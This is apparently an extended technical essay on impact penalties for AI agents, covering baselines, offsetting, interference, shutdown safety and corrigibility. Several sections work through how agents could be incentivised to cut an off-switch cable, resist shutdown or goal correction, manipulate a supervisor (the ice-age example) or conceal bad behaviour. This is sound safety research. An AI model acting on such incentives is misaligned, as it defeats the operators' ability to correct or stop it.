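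The agent starts at home with the door closed and a vase standing inside ($x_H$). It opens the door and steps out, leaving the door open and the vase intact ($x_{OV}$). If it does nothing there, the wind knocks the vase over ($x_{OB}$). If it goes straight to the store, the vase is broken when it arrives ($x_{SB}$). If it closes the door first ($x_{CV}$), the vase is still intact when it arrives ($x_{SV}$). Closing the door offsets the agent's own earlier action and is clearly what people would want.

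Under the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout from $x_{OV}$. It receives this penalty whether or not it then closes the door. The broken vase is already the default outcome at $x_{OV}$, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The initial inaction baseline still compares the agent's world with $x_H$, where the vase is intact, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

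In the table's example, reaching the store earns a reward of 20 and a change in the vase's fate incurs a penalty of 5. Other changes are ignored, and the initial inaction baseline is applied only once, at the end of the trip.

| Baseline and deviation measure | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 15 | 15 |
| Stepwise inaction, gains and losses | 15 | 10 |
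| Initial inaction, either measure | 15 | 20 |

If the stepwise measure counts only losses, the agent is indifferent between closing the door and leaving it open, so it will leave the door open if closing it takes any extra time. If the measure also counts gains, it penalizes the agent once for endangering the vase and again for saving it.

In Krakovna's other example, from her 2020 post on baselines (published as Vika), a car has to drive from A to B along a straight road. It starts at rest ($s_0$) and accelerates ($s_1$), then keeps a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. If the agent does nothing at $s_1$, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian ($s_2$), then continues along the road ($s_3$). To avoid this, the agent has to stop ($s_4$) and then accelerate again ($s_5$).

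Let $G$ be the reward for reaching B, $K$ the penalty for the pedestrian's death, and $c \geq 0$ any penalty for braking. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent pays $K$ when it accelerates at $s_0$, because the collision is what follows if it then does nothing. Its options are worth:

- 0 if it stays at A;
- $G - K$ if it runs the light;
- $G - K - c$ if it brakes and then drives on.

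Braking is therefore never better than hitting the pedestrian. If $K$ is larger than $G$, the agent doesn't set off, even though a safe journey is possible. If $K$ is smaller, it sets off and has no reason to stop. No penalty weight makes braking the best choice. Under the initial inaction baseline, the same journey is worth $G - K$ if the agent runs the light and $G$ if it brakes, again ignoring any other changes.

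Because the stepwise baseline includes whatever the agent has already set in motion, it removes the incentive to return the vase to the belt, but also the incentive to close the door or stop the car. Longer rollouts don't help, because the rollouts already predict the harm correctly, and the agent is penalized for it before it has a chance to prevent it.

The commenter adamShimi asked whether a baseline should distinguish between defaults that should happen and those that shouldn't. Krakovna replied that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment. Turner suggested training a simpler policy to serve as the default in place of inaction. If that policy stopped at red lights, the rollout from $s_1$ would contain no collision, and the agent would be penalized for the death only if it ran the light. This would solve the example, but designers would first need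 a default policy they trusted to drive. Lindner and colleagues note that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge can take a long time and isn't always feasible.

### Using the task reward to protect the result

Krakovna's remedy is to keep the initial inaction baseline and let the task reward discourage harmful offsetting. In the conveyor-belt task, designers would give the agent a reward of 1 in every state with an intact vase, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. Putting the vase back would then save the agent 0.05 per step in the first calculation above, but lose it 1 per step. In general, the agent keeps the result of its work as long as

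$$r_{\text{done}} > \lambda \cdot d,$$

where $r_{\text{done}}$ is the reward per step while the task remains done and $d$ is the deviation, per step, that the agent could remove by undoing it.

She argues that this division of labour is sensible because designers cannot be expected to list everything an agent should leave alone, but they do have to specify what it should achieve, including the effects that make up the task. The remedy assumes that designers can identify those effects and keep rewarding the agent for them. It also assumes that the reward stays larger than the penalty. A world with a cure for cancer grows less like a world without one over time, so a reward that at first keeps the agent from undoing the cure may be too small by the tenth year.

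Lindner and colleagues raise three objections, including the one about tasks with no clear point of completion. They also argue that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. This is a problem mainly if the side effects help the agent finish sooner or keep the task done. If it can get the same reward without them, the penalty still gives it a reason to avoid them. The third objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that researchers need a new baseline that allows only desirable offsetting.

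On AXRP, Filan questioned whether designers could identify the effects that matter. People want a cure for cancer so that patients can live longer and do things they otherwise couldn't. An agent might produce something that technically counts as a cure but nobody can use. Writing all the good consequences into the reward seems very hard. Krakovna agreed, and said that a solution might need information about human preferences. This is a serious weakness, because her remedy works best for tasks like saving a vase, where the result is easy to describe and has few further effects.

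If designers cannot use such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline would be a world in which the vase is off the belt and the agent has done nothing since, so the agent would have no reason to put the vase back. In the door example, the agent receives no reward until it reaches the store. Until then, the baseline is still the world in which the agent stayed at home, so it has a reason to close the door.

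This hybrid handles both examples, but only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. If the agent received one for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the broken vase would again be the default outcome. The hybrid also needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end, to detect harm that has not happened yet. Krakovna later called the idea a bit hacky.

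Naiff and Goel describe another compromise. The agent chooses a policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. It can gain by offsetting effects within this window, so it has a reason to close the door on its way to buy groceries, but no reason to reverse changes it made long before. However, the comparison misses delayed effects that appear after the window ends, and the agent still has a reason to return a rescued vase if it can do so within a few steps. Naiff and Goel think that even undesirable short-term offsetting may not be too bad. That may be true of many side effects, but in the vase example offsetting defeats the purpose of the task.

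Krakovna favoured the stepwise baseline until the door example changed her mind. By 2021 she considered the choice of baseline an open question and thought it might have no elegant answer. She wasn't satisfied with the initial inaction baseline either, because comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted seems less relevant the longer the agent operates.

### Other people's actions

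Interference concerns changes that the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues test for it with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

An agent with no impact penalty has no reason to interfere with the sushi. The starting-state baseline gives it a reason, but under either inaction baseline the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. Krakovna has warned that an agent with an incentive to interfere might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and prevent people from eliminating options.

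The future-tasks paper defines interference formally. Imagine that the agent has no task and receives only the auxiliary reward that is supposed to discourage side effects. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total discounted auxiliary reward it expects from policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the baseline:

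$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

In other words, an agent with nothing to do should have no reason to do anything.

A two-state example shows how easily this condition fails. Let $x_0$ be a world with the sushi on the belt and $x_1$ a world in which somebody has eaten it. The baseline policy irreversibly moves the world from $x_0$ to $x_1$, but the agent can also keep it in $x_0$. Suppose the agent is rewarded for its ability to carry out possible future tasks, without any comparison to a baseline. It can reach both states from $x_0$, but only one from $x_1$. With a discount factor of 0.9, two equally likely future tasks and $\beta = 1$, stopping the meal is worth 0.855 from the second step onward, and allowing it is worth 0.45. In general, the agent gains by interfering when $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that the future task is to reach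 $x_0$ and $x_1$ respectively, so the incentive disappears only if the future task is much more likely to be reaching $x_1$.

The full future-tasks method adds the imaginary twin that follows the baseline policy. In a deterministic environment, Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy can then beat the baseline. If the agent needs $n$ steps for a future task and its twin needs $n'$, the agent receives

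$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} \leq \gamma^{n'},$$

and it already gets $\gamma^{n'}$ by doing exactly what its twin does.

The proof fails if chance is involved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase. If the agent and its twin face separate random events, both vases survive with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ when the agent does nothing. If the agent guards its own vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so it gains by getting in the person's way. If both worlds shared the same random events, the probability would be 0.9 either way and the agent would gain nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest sharing the random events, which is easy in a simulation because a program can reuse the same random numbers, but they don't know how to do this in the real world.

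Filan pointed out another gap in the definition. It specifies which policy should be best when there is no task, but not how to rank the others. When the agent has a task, it has to depart from the baseline somehow, and the definition doesn't specify which departures count as interference. Krakovna agreed that the definition was not the final answer.

### Paying for everyone's effects or only one's own

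In the sushi example, the person would do the same thing whether or not the agent were there. Usually, though, people react to what an agent does, which makes it unclear who caused which effects. Turner illustrated this in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* with a small forest fire in California. Someone might light it, deliberately persuade another person to light it, unintentionally incite another person to light it, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. The first person's action leads to the fire in every case, but people assign responsibility very differently.

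Turner tried to define which effects a machine is responsible for when it shares a world with a human. The simplest rule compares what happens with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. He objected that this rule doesn't account for the human's right to change their mind in response to the machine. If a robot pushes a vase to the left and its owner then decides to break the vase, the robot is penalized for its owner's decision.

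His final rule uses two simulations for each step of the machine's plan, one where the machine stops just after the step and one where it stops just before. The rule is meant to leave out the human's free responses. It penalizes the machine only for effects that appear in the first simulation but not the second, and that also occur when the machine carries out the whole plan. The last condition covers a machine that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. The vase would break if the machine stopped after the push, but it doesn't break if the machine finishes the plan, so there is no penalty.

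This rule seems to handle the open door correctly. It would penalize the agent for the vase if the agent left the door open, but not if it closed the door. It would also penalize the agent for breaking a rescued vase by returning it to the belt. However, Turner assumed that the agent predicts everything perfectly and can identify every relevant agent, and that the world divides neatly into separate side effects. The rule also gives the agent credit for a catch it hasn't yet made, which matters if somebody switches it off first.

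The exemption for other people's choices creates a new problem, scapegoating. Suppose a broken vase would shorten an agent's route. Left alone, a person in the room will break the vase with probability 0.05. The agent could lock the person out, which reduces the probability to 0, or try to talk them into breaking the vase, which raises the probability to 0.90. The table shows the expected penalty, in broken vases, under three rules, assuming the actions' other effects are not penalized.

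| What the agent pays for | Leaves the person alone | Locks the person out | Talks the person into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every breakage | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Only breakages that are not someone else's choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any change in the chance of breakage compared with inaction | 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

An agent penalized for everyone's effects has a reason to restrain people, while one penalized only for its own has a reason to get others to act for it, by threats if necessary. Turner suspected that this tradeoff might be fundamental. He asked how a measure that doesn't refer to human values could distinguish a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something ordinary, after which the person decides to break it.

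A commenter thought Turner was too pessimistic about penalizing the agent for human reactions, because restraining people is itself a large effect, so the agent might just avoid influencing them unduly. The last row of the table supports this, since the agent does best by leaving the person alone. Comparing the world with inaction avoids both problems here because it measures only the difference the agent made, regardless of who chose the breakage.

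Under the initial inaction baseline, this escape doesn't last. Suppose that a robot makes lunch, and its owner uses the free hour to go out and buy a lamp. In the baseline, the owner would have cooked and there would be no lamp. The impact measure penalizes the robot for the lamp, so the robot would have done better to keep its owner at home. Each useful thing an agent does changes what people do next, so over time it has a growing incentive to steer them back toward the lives they would have led without it. Turner described a similar proposal as locking people into one history of the world. He also noted that if an AI did nothing, its developers might well conclude that the design had failed and build another. The baseline would then contain the effects of a different AI.

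The stepwise baseline does better. With rollouts that include people's predicted reactions, the robot is penalized for the expected consequences of making lunch when it makes it. The purchase is then part of the default, so the robot has no reason to prevent it. An agent that persuades someone to break a vase receives the predicted penalty of 0.85 when it speaks, so it cannot avoid the penalty by acting through somebody else. But, as with the door, once the agent has persuaded the person, the breakage is the default and the agent has no reason to talk them out of it.

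Turner claimed in 2018 that AUP avoids both clinginess and scapegoating. The clinginess claim is well supported, since under AUP the agent can always avoid further penalties by doing nothing, whatever other people do. The scapegoating claim is weaker, because a vase broken far away adds hardly anything to the AUP penalty. The agent could persuade somebody there to break one and incur almost no penalty.

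All of these baselines also depend on how well the agent predicts people. If it cannot foresee how someone will react to a remark, it receives no penalty for the reaction, either when it speaks or later, when the reaction has become the default. The commenter who defended penalties for human reactions warned that this gives an agent an incentive to act through effects that are too hard to model.

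## Shutdown safety and corrigibility

An agent has to predict what people will do, including whether its operators will switch it off. Shutdown safety concerns the effects of stopping the agent partway through a plan, while corrigibility concerns whether the agent lets people stop it. An agent can have either without the other. A cooking robot that freezes on command is corrigible, but its plan was not shutdown-safe if freezing leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove. A robot vacuum cleaner that locks its own battery compartment could stop anywhere in the room without doing harm, but it prevents people from stopping it.

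### Plans that are safe only when finished

Turner wanted shutdown safety because some plans have a low impact only if they are completed, and operators can hardly switch an agent off if stopping it partway could do damage. Even without a shutdown, one failed step in such a plan can do the same damage. If a plan has 100 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, at least one step fails in about 63% of cases. Turner questioned whether a measure should score juggling bombs as low impact on the condition that the juggler is good.

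To state the property formally, let a plan consist of the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and let $I$ be the impact of a course of action compared with doing nothing from the start. The plan is shutdown-safe under an impact limit $L$ if

$$I(a_1, \dots, a_k, \varnothing, \varnothing, \dots) \leq L \quad \text{for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, n.$$

The condition requires that an agent can carry out any initial part of the plan, then do nothing, and stay within the limit. An ordinary limit checks only the finished plan, $k = n$. A measure is shutdown-safe if it penalises every plan that breaks the condition, even if the plan would be harmless when finished.

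AUP's long-term penalty is meant to make an agent safe to shut down partway through a plan. It penalizes each action separately, comparing what the agent could achieve if it stopped just after the action with what it could achieve if it stopped just before. In both cases, the agent waits until the plan would have ended. Suppose a juggling agent could achieve 0.9 on its only auxiliary goal if nothing explodes and 0.1 if a bomb goes off. Throwing the bomb and then stopping lowers this value from 0.9 to 0.1, and catching it raises the value back to 0.9. The penalty is 0.8 for the throw and another 0.8 for the catch, although the completed performance leaves the value unchanged.

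Turner argued informally that an AUP agent would therefore stay within its allotted impact if somebody shut it down. One can make the argument exact. Let $v_u(k)$ be the agent's prospects on goal $u$ if it carries out the first $k$ actions and then waits, and let $w_u$ be the goal's weight. For any plan the agent would choose,

$$\sum_u w_u\,|v_u(k) - v_u(0)| \;\leq\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_u w_u\,|v_u(j) - v_u(j-1)| \;\leq\; N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit}.$$

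The left side is the impact of stopping after $k$ actions. It cannot exceed the sum of the penalties so far, because a total change is never larger than the sum of its steps. Those penalties together cannot exceed the budget, so the impact cannot either. If the environment is random, the same holds on average.

This guarantee covers only the agent's abilities as the agent predicts them. It also assumes that waiting and being off are alike. Turner thought they affect the outside world similarly, which seems right while the wait lasts. But after the wait, AUP measures what the agent could achieve if it went back to work. For example, an agent might stop while filling a bath and flood the house. If the agent could repair the house in a week, the flood barely lowers its score, even though the owner has switched the agent off and has to do the repairs alone.

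The wait also ends with the epoch. With 50 years left in the epoch, AUP counts a leak that would begin in five years as something the agent lets happen. With one year left, the same leak would begin after the wait, when the calculation assumes the agent is active again and can prevent it. Turner listed this weakening of the long-term penalty among AUP's flaws.

### Machinery that keeps running

He also left open whether it matters that an agent's operations may continue after the agent has stopped. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, gives the example of an AI that paints a car pink by building self-replicating nanomachines. Pressing a shutdown button stops the AI, but it might not affect the nanomachines already made. Yudkowsky proposes a separate abort button. The AI designs the machines in advance so that, at any time, an abort instruction makes all of them quietly destroy themselves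 with very little further action by the AI.

In the notation above, a plan is abortable if for every $k$ there is some short sequence of abort actions that brings the impact within $L$. Shutdown safety is the special case in which that sequence is empty.

The formal condition already counts whatever the machines are predicted to do after the AI stops. If they would consume the neighbourhood, the plan fails. If they would finish painting one car and then fall apart, it passes, even though pressing the shutdown button would not preserve the car's original colour. A more serious problem arises when the prediction is wrong, for example because a flaw keeps the machines replicating. This is also when operators are most likely to press the button.

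Requiring everything an agent has built or started to stop when the agent is shut down would be too strict. A pacemaker, for example, should keep working after the AI that built it goes offline. It seems better to add an abort button, especially one that operators can use themselves without relying on an AI they no longer trust.

Shutdown safety also gives the agent more reason to use machinery that can keep running without it. An agent that steers a car itself fails the condition because the car crashes if the agent stops. Turner suggested in a discussion with Krakovna that the agent could instead build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. The passenger would then be safe if somebody switched the agent off, but doing so would no longer stop the car.

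### The half-built nuclear plant

One of Filan's test cases, which the researcher Adam Gleave suggested to him, has an AI building a working nuclear power plant. The AI has built most of the plant, which will soon start operating, but has not yet added the safety features. If the AI does no more work, the plant will release dangerous radiation into the surrounding area. Filan thought the AI should obviously add the safety features.

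Suppose the impact limit $L$ is 3, and the impact is 1 for a finished plant, 20 for a plant without safety features, and 0.5 for safety features without a reactor. The table shows the impact if the AI stops at each stage.

| The AI stops after | Reactor first | Safety features first |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One stage | 20 | 0.5 |
| Both stages | 1 | 1 |

Both plans end with the same plant, but under a shutdown-safe measure with this limit, the AI may start with the safety features and not with the reactor. Filan presented the case as a test of whether a measure depends too much on the order of operations. Here the dependence is useful, because a sensible builder would also start with the safety features, so that nothing dangerous is left if work stops.

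Some jobs cannot be ordered so that stopping is safe at every stage. A surgical robot has to pass through a period when stopping would kill the patient, so a strict limit forbids the operation. Turner listed as an open question whether some formulation could allow low-impact plans with high-impact beginnings and still be shutdown-safe. The condition stated here cannot, because it excludes exactly those plans. Designers could relax it by weighting the impact at each stage by the chance that the AI stops there. If the chance of stopping while the reactor is unprotected is one in a thousand, the expected impact of that stage falls from 20 to 0.02. But the same reasoning would excuse a good juggler, and an agent that misjudges its plans will probably also misjudge how soon people will want to stop it.

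The plant causes a different problem once it is half built. The AI may have half built it by mistake or taken over the site from a human contractor. As with the open door, the stepwise inaction baseline treats the harm as the default outcome, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to add the safety features. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, adding them increases the penalty by 19, the difference between 20 and 1. The task reward may not help either, because a plant without safety features still produces electricity.

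The penalty for finishing also grows with the danger. Krakovna made this point with the example of a car that will leave the road unless the agent steers. The more people there are at the roadside, the more steering changes the outcome compared with doing nothing, so the penalty for steering is larger. With enough people at risk, the agent prefers to let the car crash. Turner's proposed check on the agent's intentions would make the plant case worse, because it penalises any action that does not advance the agent's own goal, and safety features may add nothing to the plant's output.

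Filan wanted an AI to be able to carry out tasks that would be impossible if somebody could disable it at any point. Shutdown safety restricts exactly those tasks, so he and Turner disagreed about whether the AI should begin them, but they could still agree on whether it should finish one it had started. A penalty at every step, based on a rollout and the initial inaction baseline, would discourage the AI from building the reactor first. It would also encourage the AI to make a half-built plant safe, because the penalty would be 20 per step until the plant was safe and 1 per step afterwards. However, this baseline also rewards the AI for putting a rescued vase back on the belt.

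### Whether the penalty makes an agent less corrigible

Turner used "corrigibility" to mean an agent's tendency to accept correction and deactivation. He required that an impact measure not reduce this tendency in any circumstance. A measure that left a rebellious agent just as rebellious would satisfy this requirement.

He used two results about off-switches to support the claim that AUP meets the requirement. Let $a_{\text{avoid}}$ be an action that prevents anyone from disabling the agent, and let $a_{\text{switch}}$ be the action by which the agent shuts itself off. By Lemma 4, an agent that prefers doing nothing to both actions under its original goal $u_A$ still does so after designers add AUP's penalty. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero and other penalties cannot be negative, so adding the penalty cannot make either action more attractive.

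This proof works if "doing nothing" means doing nothing for the rest of the plan. If it means waiting for one step, later penalties also matter. Suppose a robot can fetch a box through a hallway, breaking a vase, for a utility of 0.9 and a scaled penalty of 0.6. It can also go through a cupboard by cutting its off-switch cable, for a utility of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.2. The penalty for cutting the cable is small because the robot does not expect anyone to use the switch. Waiting one step lowers the utility by 0.01. Without the penalty, waiting and then taking the hallway is worth 0.89, more than the 0.8 for cutting the cable. With the penalty, cutting the cable at once is worth 0.60 and the best option after waiting is worth 0.59, so the impact measure gives the robot a reason to disable its off-switch.

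Turner's check on intentions would close this gap. Whenever the condition of Lemma 4 holds, disabling the switch serves the robot's original goal no better than waiting, so the check assigns a prohibitive penalty to disabling it. The lemma therefore requires either the check or the narrow reading of "doing nothing".

### Why resisting an expected shutdown costs so much

Theorem 3 covers the more worrying agent, for which avoiding shutdown is strictly the best action under its original goal. Let $U$ be the additional utility, after penalties, that it expects to gain if nobody disables it. The agent accepts shutdown whenever

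$$U < \frac{\text{Penalty}(a_{\text{avoid}})}{N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit}}.$$

Since the goal is worth at most 1, every agent accepts shutdown if the right side is greater than 1. Turner thought the right side would almost always be much greater than 1 with a conservative budget.

In his example, an agent lives in a row of three squares and has three equally weighted auxiliary goals, one for being in each square. It believes with 95% confidence that a person is about to switch it off. If it does nothing and is switched off, it can no longer achieve any of the goals, because a deactivated agent receives no observations and every utility function gives an empty record a score of 0. If it disables the switch, it can still reach any square, so it could score 1 on each goal. Disabling the switch therefore raises the score it can expect to achieve on each goal by 0.95 compared with doing nothing,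 and AUP penalises gains as well as losses. With $N = 1$ and an ImpactUnit of 0.5, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is 1.9, which exceeds the maximum score of 1 on any goal. The agent therefore lets the person switch it off, even if it is one step from the square it wants.

Relative reachability in its usual form does not provide this protection, because it counts only losses and so would give a penalty of 0 here. Krakovna expected that a version that also counted gains would provide the protection, but she had not tested one.

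The agent has no reason to hurry its shutdown either. In the 5% of cases where the person would have left it on, shutting itself off destroys abilities it would have kept, which incurs a scaled penalty of 0.1.

If the agent thinks shutdown is very unlikely, the penalty for disabling the switch is tiny, only 0.002 at a probability of 0.1%. But disabling the switch helps the agent only if somebody would have used it, so the benefit shrinks in the same proportion. The small penalty is therefore usually enough. It failed in the case of the cable because cutting the cable was also useful for another reason. If the agent later sees a person taking out the switch, it predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing, and the penalty for resisting becomes high again.

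All of this depends on comparing each action with inaction. In a 2020 discussion, adamShimi asked about comparing it with the current state instead, meaning the agent's prospects just before it acts. Turner liked the idea but thought it would create strong incentives to avoid shutdown. Before acting, the agent is on and can still avoid shutdown, so its prospects on each goal are 1. The table gives the scaled penalties in the three-square example.

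| Action | Compared with inaction | Compared with the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.9 |
| Disable the off-switch | 1.9 | 0 |
| Shut itself off | 0.1 | 2.0 |

With the current state as the reference, the impact measure penalizes the agent for letting a person switch it off but not for resisting. Both columns use the same auxiliary goals and deviation measure, so the change of reference alone turns a corrigible agent into one that resists shutdown.

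### The price of the protection

The protection in Theorem 3 weakens as designers raise the budget. Suppose shutdown is certain, the agent's average prospects would otherwise be 0.2, and $N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit}$ is 0.3. The scaled penalty for resisting is then about 0.67, so an agent that expects to gain 0.9 by staying on will resist. Krakovna asked Turner whether a larger $N$ might weaken the protection in this way. He replied that it would not, because $N$ is in the denominator of the penalty. But a larger denominator makes the penalty smaller, so her concern was justified.

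Krakovna also objected that AUP cannot distinguish a supervisor's off-switch from an ordinary obstacle. Theorem 3 applies to anything that may disable the agent. If a shelf is about to fall on a robot, stepping aside preserves its abilities just as disabling the switch would, so AUP penalises both equally. It likewise penalises a robot for recharging before its battery runs out. Turner counted this as a success because it suppresses self-protection in general. Krakovna thought it a serious drawback, and preferred to look first for a more specialised way to make agents interruptible. Some recent proofs of corrigibility combine an impact penalty with separate terms for deference and for keeping the switch accessible.

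Her position seems stronger for a robot that has to work unattended, and Turner's for the use he had in mind, a system that answers technical questions. People can recharge such a system themselves, and little is lost if it makes no effort to survive.

Both results also cover only deactivation, which is half of Turner's definition; the other half is changing the agent's goal. Turner argued that AUP gives an agent no reason to favour or oppose such a change, because its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals does not depend on what its own goal is. This is true of the AUP penalty, but the agent's original goal still gives it a reason to oppose the change. Preventing the change also barely affects the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so it does not incur the large penalty that deters the agent from interfering with its off-switch.

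A temporary shutdown has the same weakness. Suppose operators want to turn the agent off for an hour, correct its goal and turn it on again. If the agent expects this, its prospects on the auxiliary goals might be 0.98 if it allows the pause and 1 if it refuses. With the same budget of 0.3, the penalty for refusing is only about 0.07, and keeping its present goal may be worth far more to it. Turner listed as an open problem how an agent would reason about being shut off and reactivated. This problem matters a great deal for corrigibility, since operators who want to correct an agent will usually want to use it again.

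Turner expected a further benefit, which he called *approval incentives*. An AUP agent is penalised for changing the probability that people will shut it down. If its operators commit to shutting it down only after bad behaviour, or at the end of the epoch, it has a reason to behave well. The incentive covers only behaviour that people can detect, and Turner accepted that the agent might still do small bad things if practically sure that nobody would find out. He also listed concealment among the tactics an agent might use to lower its penalty.

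Shah worried that the incentive might be too strong. Perhaps people accept the reference action that defines the unit of impact, but almost any other action makes them slightly more likely to turn the agent off. If an action raises that probability from 1% to 1.5%, and the agent's average prospects are near 1, the penalty is about 0.005. With an ImpactUnit of 0.0001 and $N = 10$, this penalty counts for five times as much as the agent could gain by fully achieving its goal. The agent would have to avoid any action that made its operators even mildly uneasy, and that might rule out most useful actions.

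### The supervisor who asks for an ice age

An agent that is safe to interrupt and willing to be switched off can still undermine the people in charge. Filan's supervisor example, adapted from Arbital, shows how an impact penalty can encourage this. An AI receives one task a day. One evening it works out that tomorrow's task will probably be to cause a new ice age. It can do nothing until morning or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead.

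Suppose each completed task is worth 1, and the penalties are 50 for the ice age, 0.1 for lunch and 0.2 for the manipulation. If the AI waits, its best choice tomorrow is to refuse the task, for a total of 0. If it manipulates the supervisor, it gets $1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$. Without an impact penalty, either task would be worth 1 and the AI would gain nothing by manipulating anyone. The measure therefore creates the incentive to manipulate, contrary to Turner's requirement that it never make an agent less corrigible. Lemma 4 and Theorem 3 don't apply, because nobody is trying to switch the AI off.

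Filan believed that every published method failed this test in its default form. A commenter suggested that most measures with a stepwise inaction baseline would pass. Filan at first disagreed, then withdrew his reply after noticing that these measures often assume the AI does nothing after the current action in both of the futures they compare. If the AI does nothing from this evening on, the supervisor asks for an ice age but does not get one, so these measures give the manipulation no credit for preventing it. This removes one reason to manipulate, but the AI in the calculation still has another, because it plans ahead and prefers a task it can complete with a small penalty. Arbital attributes the problem to agents that plan across several tasks, and adds that if programmers can exempt certain consequences from the penalty, such an agent may try to influence what they exempt.

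An AI that considered only today's task would have no such motive. Filan mentioned other possible solutions, such as limiting the AI's ability to predict its assignments or to manipulate people, or designing it to be corrigible by some means other than the impact measure.

Filan was less certain that manipulation is always wrong. A company that sells copies of an AI to thousands of customers may not want any of them to be able to order an ice age, and some people had argued that the AI should then steer customers away from ordering one. He thought manipulation was much more clearly wrong when the operator represents a bargain among everyone affected, as in a project to make the Earth more habitable. An AI that manipulated this operator would be overriding a legitimate decision because the decision had a high impact score.

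The case for manipulation is weak even with untrustworthy customers. The AI can wait until morning and openly refuse, which prevents the ice age just as well and lets the company see what the customer asked for.

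## Consistency over time, successor agents and robustness

The AI in the ice age example manipulates its supervisor to influence a decision a day away. An agent might also limit its own later decisions, or hand them to another agent, if that lowers its penalty. Turner required that a measure give the agent no reason to do either.

### Wanting the same thing later

Suppose you mean to get up at six but expect to switch off the alarm and go back to sleep. You might put the clock across the bedroom, accepting a small inconvenience in the evening to limit what you can do in the morning. Your preferences are dynamically inconsistent because you expect to want something different later. If they were consistent, you would leave the clock by the bed.

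Changing a plan because of new information is not inconsistent. If you learn at six that your early meeting is cancelled, you can go back to sleep without going against what you wanted the night before. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the philosopher Schwarz sets such cases aside by considering agents with stable desires who learn nothing relevant between choices. Schwarz finds that some forms of causal decision theory violate the plausible principle that such an agent can rationally carry out any plan it can rationally choose.

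To state the property for an agent with an impact penalty, let $U_t(p)$ be the value, after penalties, that the agent assigns to plan $p$ at time $t$. Let $U_{t+i}(p)$ be the value it assigns after carrying out the first $i$ actions. The agent is dynamically consistent if

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[U_{t+i}(p)\big] = U_t(p)$$

for every plan and every $i$. Its opinion of a plan may rise or fall as it learns more, but it cannot predict in advance which way.

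Turner's Theorem 4 states that the 2018 version of AUP has this property if the ImpactUnit stays constant. The agent keeps a record of past penalties, so carrying out an action moves its penalty from the future to the past and leaves the total the same. Suppose a plan scores 0.9 on the agent's goal and its three actions have scaled penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The plan is worth 0.5 at the start. After two actions, the agent has 0.3 in past penalties and expects another 0.1, so the plan is still worth 0.5.

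The theorem has an exception that Turner did not mention. His formula ignores past penalties when evaluating a plan to do nothing, which is why the agent with the unlucky button eventually gives up. Consider a job with two stages, which have scaled penalties of 0.4 and 0.3. A half-finished job is worth 0.3 and a finished one 0.9. At first, the whole job is worth 0.2 after penalties, stopping halfway is worth −0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent starts work. After one stage, finishing is still worth 0.2, but stopping is now worth 0.3 because the formula ignores the 0.4 penalty for that option. The agent therefore abandons a job it had rationally chosen to finish. This would be especially bad if the half-finished job were a reactor without its safety features.

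Turner argued that the full design, in which the ImpactUnit is the smallest non-zero estimate so far, is also consistent, because the agent scales present and future penalties in the same way and never expects its model of the world to change in a particular direction. However, the agent can expect the *smallest* estimate to fall. If the unit is now 0.5 and the next estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the smallest value will average 0.45. With $N = 1$, an action with a raw penalty of 0.1 has a scaled penalty of 0.2 today and an expected scaled penalty of 0.225 tomorrow. Turner's argument therefore holds only if the agent predicts the later unit when it plans, instead of assuming the unit will stay the same.

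### Paying for fewer options

In 2020, Armstrong described an agent with an AUP penalty that would give up some reward to restrict its own later actions. A robot on a grid earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, so moving from $n$ to $m$ steps away from that button has a penalty of $|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$ times the auxiliary reward.

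The robot's starting point and the blue button are both 7 steps from the red button. The robot can reach blue by a short route of 8 steps, which passes within 3 steps of red, or by a long route of 46 steps, which takes it up to 30 steps from red. If the auxiliary reward is 1, the penalties for each step add up to $2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$ on the short route and $2(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$ on the long one.

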